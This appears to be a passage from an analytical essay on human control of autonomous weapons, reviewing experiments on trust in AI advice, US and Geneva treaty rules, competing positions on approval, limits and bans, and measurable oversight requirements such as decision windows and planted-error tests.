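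The researchers interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know most have learned when to question it.

The pattern fits this explanation, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker because the researchers didn't compare what people thought they knew about AI with what they really knew. The study also had few high scorers. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The peak was close to the average score, so the people who relied most on AI were ordinary members of the public.

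The curve also includes every switch, whether it corrected a mistake or created one. During practice, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, or 53 percent, barely better than guessing. Someone that unsure has good reason to listen to any adviser who might know more. Participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence. As their background in AI increased, the share of their AI-prompted switches that were correct rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent, which suggests that knowledge helped them choose when to switch.

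### Stated trust and behaviour

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment with the same task, which allows a direct comparison between what people say about AI and what they do. In May 2025, the researchers invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take part for a small course bonus, and 236 (44.6 percent) did. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

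The cadets and the public expressed almost the same trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the public switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the cadets. Across both groups, neither people's beliefs about AI nor their background in it predicted whether they followed wrong advice, although the analysis of background tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curved relationship.

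The researchers think the cadets' training may explain their better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets may also have paid more attention. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, many of whom may have been clicking through without looking closely. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of effort. Another difference is that the public did the task in 2022, before AI chatbots were in wide use.

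The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of cases, and conclude that disuse was much more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful. For the cadets, it covers 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which they got AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent = 519), so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then count as rejecting correct advice.

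In the nine-country survey, stated trust mattered in one respect. People who trusted AI more than average switched more often when the researchers described the algorithm as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to people who trusted it less. In the harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice. These rounds always came last, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed.

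Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can also approve systems they don't trust, and calls this a serious problem. A commander may reasonably switch on a gun whose software she distrusts because incoming rockets would otherwise kill her soldiers. The danger is greater for the operator in the wooded valley, who may distrust the software's labels under trees but let the countdown run because another drone needs her attention. If surveyed the next day, she could still truthfully say that she doesn't trust the software.

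Her answer would still be useful to her commander. If operators say they distrust the software but approve nearly everything it proposes, the commander has reason to find out whether they lack time, evidence or permission to refuse. Training them to be more sceptical would do little, because they already are. None of these surveys includes such questions for the Ukrainian operators who now use drones with automated targeting in combat.

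## Rules that require human control, tested against the evidence

An operator may satisfy the main rules on human control even while approving strikes by software she distrusts. The American rule and the text that governments negotiated in Geneva both call for human judgment, but neither sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of machines per operator.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

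The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. It requires that the people who command or operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, explains that "appropriate" deliberately has no fixed meaning, because the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and even the function within one weapon. A system that defends against drones may need less live human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into) used in a city.

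A commander can therefore exercise the required judgment before launch, by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. A rule that required control of each shot would forbid this. Under the stricter view in the Lieber Institute article, people must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system "when necessary". But Wood (2026) notes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that attack without anyone intervening at the time.

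Wood also quotes the directive's more specific requirements that a weapon be easy for trained operators to understand, give them clear feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements help with knowledge, ability and power, but not with time. They also cover knowledge of the weapon more than of the target. An operator can know that her drone is armed and tracking a truck without knowing that the people beside it are farmers. A procedure for holding fire doesn't guarantee power either. Patriot's launcher safeguard failed in 2003 when, by one account, an officer didn't know what his order would do.

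In March 2026, American diplomats in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". That wording describes the operator's attitude but not their influence over the weapon. A tired operator with ten seconds to decide can act in good faith, and as carefully as the time allows, and still be unable to change the outcome.

American delegations argue that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would hamper forces fighting enemies who ignore them, and that people remain accountable whatever the machine does. They have a good case against a single standard for every weapon. But the person held accountable for a strike may have had no way to prevent it. The Lieber Institute article itself warns that the flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive" without additions such as minimum review protocols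 and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons. He wanted that control to cover "individual attacks". Wood thinks some states came to see the phrase as too political, and the group moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December.

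The change of wording also left room for less direct control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked governments whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand.

On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a set of elements for a future agreement. The definition, quoted in the lawyer Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its purpose. On that reading, Patriot would probably count even when its crew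 has set it to require their approval before firing.

The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that the attackers themselves have identified. The definition would cover a drone that may attack any launcher in the wooded valley, but apparently not a drone sent against one formation of launchers that scouts had already found.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text affirms the need for human control and judgment. The draft that governments debated that week listed four ways to provide it, which Bonnie Docherty described in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026):

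- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the use is lawful
- limits on the type of target, time, area, scale and number of engagements
- assurance that only a person can change the targets or the mission's limits
- the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon

Shortly before the adoption, Turkey mentioned the provision on mission limits while commenting on paragraphs that governments had already agreed, so some version of it probably survived. Turkey said it understood the provision to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorized earlier, and that nothing in the text should require constant direct control.

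The adopted text is weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and that the final version dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called predictable and reliable targeting functions essential to meaningful human control in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC was right, because a commander can't set sensible limits for a weapon without knowing how it will behave within them.

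| Condition | American directive | Geneva draft and the changes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An understandable weapon and feedback on its status | A person who can assess legality, but the final text dropped predictability and explainability |
| Time | Whatever is "appropriate" | Limits on how long the weapon operates, with no minimum time for a decision |
| Ability | Trained operators | A responsible chain of command, with no limit on workload among the four measures |
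| Power | Procedures for switching functions on and off | Only a person can change the targets, and someone can deactivate the weapon |

The greatest weakness of both rules is that they don't ensure the operator has enough time to decide well. A drone limited to an hour of operation can still leave its operator only ten seconds to judge each target. Being able to deactivate the drone also does little good if it strikes before she understands what it is attacking.

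In a network of weapons and sensors, one drone may find a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and these roles can change during the mission. EJIL: Talk! points out that people may therefore not be able to determine in advance which combination makes up the autonomous weapon. The person who can switch off the attacking drone may not know which sensor supplied its target or how reliable that sensor is.

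### The vote and the two-year mandate

In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to negotiate rules. allAfrica reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what a large majority wants.

The CCW's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

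### Approval of every attack

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who helped write the paper on inherent and induced time shortages, want a person to approve each attack by default. They allow exceptions for some weapons and situations, particularly defence against incoming munitions.

The best argument for the default is that some facts become available only after the machine has found something. Sari (2026), in a working paper from the University of Exeter, divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which person or object is the target. In the valley, a commander can decide before launch that rocket launchers are lawful targets, and she can test how well the software recognizes them. But she can't know whether the long vehicle under the trees is a rocket launcher until the drone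 finds it. Sari concludes that nobody can completely fulfill the duty when activating the weapon. This doesn't settle whether a person must complete the verification, because people and machines may share the steps.

Wood objects that a strict demand for control over every attack is a "ban in disguise". Such a demand would rule out many anti-missile systems, as well as active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle. It could also rule out ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads, if each strike counts as a separate attack. He adds that "attack" in the law of war can mean a larger operation.

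Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions answer much of this objection, but a force could stretch them by claiming that every battle is too fast for approval. Their distinction between inherent and induced shortages of time could limit this by allowing an exception for a missile's speed but not for a commander's wish to strike more targets per day.

Approval also has to involve some judgment. Wood argues that people who defer to a recommendation are no longer exercising control, even though they make the final choice. He calls software that encourages this "will-offloading", and thinks it can be more dangerous than an autonomous weapon whose user had to plan the attack carefully. The reported 20-second reviews in Gaza fit his description, if the unnamed sources are right. Requiring approval without limiting workload could lead operators to press a button just because the procedure requires it.

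### Limits set before launch

Wood argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control without a live supervisor, as long as it extends its user's will. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for an attack, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, people need to be only in the policy loop.

His main example is a weapon that recognizes tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but may confuse a tank with a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still in the field. She can set it to attack only if several sensors agree, never to attack anything with markings on a protected list, and to switch off after an hour. A small explosive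 charge limits the damage if she is wrong.

This approach avoids several problems that experiments have found with live supervision. The commander can think for an hour instead of ten seconds. She doesn't have to stay alert through a long watch or take over suddenly, and jamming can't cut off a decision she has already made. Before launch, she can have the knowledge, time, ability and power that real oversight requires.

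She cannot intervene after launch, so the limits she sets must still fit if the scene changes. Wood replies that this is true of every weapon, since someone can step in front of a bullet after the shot. But a drone may hunt for an hour, much longer than the second or two a bullet is in the air. Wood accepts that precautions must increase with distance and time. He also assumes that users act in good faith, know the weapon's limitations, and don't use systems that keep learning in the field.

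Wood's concept of control is undemanding in another respect. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control of it and is using it negligently. On that definition, a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still seriously endanger everyone nearby. This doesn't refute Wood, because he treats control as only one condition for using a weapon. But a treaty can't protect civilians merely by requiring that limits exist, because their protection depends on how tight the limits are and how well the weapon performs within them.

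### Banning the weapons or slowing them down

Those who want a ban doubt that either kind of control will work, and many see a live supervisor of a very fast weapon as a formality. Bainbridge's argument about the monitor's "impossible task" supports them, and so do the takeover experiments, in which remote pilots needed about four seconds to begin responding to an urgent warning. If a weapon fires within three seconds, its supervisor is mainly there to take the blame. allAfrica similarly argues that nominal supervisors offer little protection if they can't understand or influence what the system does.

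The ICRC wants a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and on those that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using an autonomous weapon against people wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law. That risk includes unlawful attacks on fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

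However, the evidence doesn't show that all live supervision is a formality. With an earlier alert, NASA's remote pilots had time to compare manoeuvres and usually to consult a controller. That is a reason to slow a weapon down when it can wait, as the drone in the valley can, even if this sometimes means losing the launcher. Slowing a missile defence would be more dangerous, because some missiles might get through.

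An enemy may also ignore a ban. This is a stronger reason to keep fast defences against its weapons than to build the same weapons, because a force can shoot down drones that hunt people without having such drones itself.

### A ship's gun and a drone in a town

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warship's radar detects a low-flying missile six kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres per second. The ship's gun has to open fire when the missile is two kilometres away, which gives the crew about 13 seconds. If four missiles arrive together, one supervisor has about three seconds for each. Requiring her approval for each shot would endanger the ship, and the power to veto would give her little real control.

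The captain can do better by setting limits before the attack. She might allow the gun to fire automatically only in one direction, at objects below 50 metres that approach the ship at more than 250 metres per second. Airliners don't normally fly that low and fast. A friendly jet might, so the captain must know where her own aircraft are and keep them out of that area. She also needs someone who can switch the gun off if the flight plan changes. Such limits would not have made up for the Gettysburg crew's lack of reliable information about their own jets.

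Suppose an army sends a drone to attack armed fighters in a square kilometre of a town for one hour. The drone detects 2,000 people, 20 of them fighters. It correctly identifies 18 of the fighters but misidentifies 1 percent of the 1,980 civilians, about 20 people, as fighters. More than half of its targets are then civilians, even though it classifies about 99 percent of people correctly. If it misidentified only one civilian in a thousand, about a tenth of its targets would still be civilians.

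A smaller area or a shorter mission would reduce the number of victims but not their share, unless the commander found a place with fewer civilians for every fighter. When she sets these limits, she also can't know who will have surrendered by the time the drone arrives. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A missile remains a military target throughout its flight, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians in the afternoon.

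The drone can wait for an answer, so the army could require an operator to approve each attack. The drone would send her about 38 possible targets an hour. If she spent a minute on each, one drone would take up 63 percent of her time, and two would give her 76 minutes of work every hour. She could therefore supervise only one, and a minute may be too short to tell a fighter from a civilian.

The three positions differ less over these cases than over the general principle. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make an exception for the ship's gun, and the ICRC's proposed rules would allow it to shoot at missiles. Wood's own reasoning counts against launching the drone in the town without a supervisor, since he says that using the anti-tank weapon he discusses near an active building site would probably be unacceptable.

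The Geneva text separates the two cases less clearly. An earlier draft allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, but the version that governments received for the final session had neither that limit nor a ban on targeting people. The drone's use would therefore depend on how its commander applied the general law of war.

### Requirements that inspectors could measure

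A minimum decision window is the most obvious requirement, but it has to allow for the queue as well as the judgment itself. A rule could require operators to finish 95 percent of their decisions before the window closes, at the busiest rate the force expects. In the earlier queueing model, the maximum number of machines per operator is then approximately

N = (μ − 3/T) / r

where μ is the number of decisions she can finish per second, T is the window in seconds and r is the number of requests each machine sends per second. The 3 comes from the 95 percent target, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Suppose each judgment takes 25 seconds on average and each drone needs one every ten minutes:

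| Decision window | Maximum drones per operator |
|---|---|
| 60 s | None |
| 90 s | 4 |
| 120 s | 9 |
| 180 s | 14 |

With a 60-second window, even one drone per operator is too many, because about 9 percent of judgments would take more than a minute even without a queue. The table also shows why a treaty shouldn't simply allow ten drones per operator: that limit would be acceptable with a three-minute window, but with 90 seconds about one decision in eight would be late. Inspectors would also have to test what happens when several requests arrive together, and the rule would have to specify what the weapon does when a decision is late. A drone that can circle should hold fire.

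Judging an operator on speed alone could reward her for approving everything. Inspectors should also plant errors in a realistic exercise, such as a field trial, and count both the errors she catches and the sound recommendations she rejects. They need to plant many errors, because an operator who misses one in ten would still catch all of 30 about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). To rule out a miss rate of one in a hundred with similar confidence, they would need about 300. If inspectors plant errors during real operations, the system must block any attack on a planted target.

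Logs would show whether operators work the same way outside the tests. For every recommendation, the system could record what was on the screen, when the window opened and closed, and when and why the operator approved or rejected it. A minimum rejection rate would be a bad rule, because operators could meet it by refusing sound recommendations at random. A drone that flies without a link has no live operator decisions to record. For such a weapon, inspectors could check the limits on its area, duration and number of attacks, and compare its tested error rate with the number of civilians likely to be there. allAfrica suggests that suppliers disclose test results and that buyers reassess a weapon after software changes. Both measures should apply to weapons with or without a live operator.

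Governments will resist some of this. Turkey insisted in Geneva that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors could measure late decisions and missed errors without seeing the code or the data. An enemy could still learn from detailed results how many decoys it takes to overload a crew. States might therefore let national inspectors keep the figures secret and publish only whether a weapon passed, though other governments would then have to trust those inspectors.
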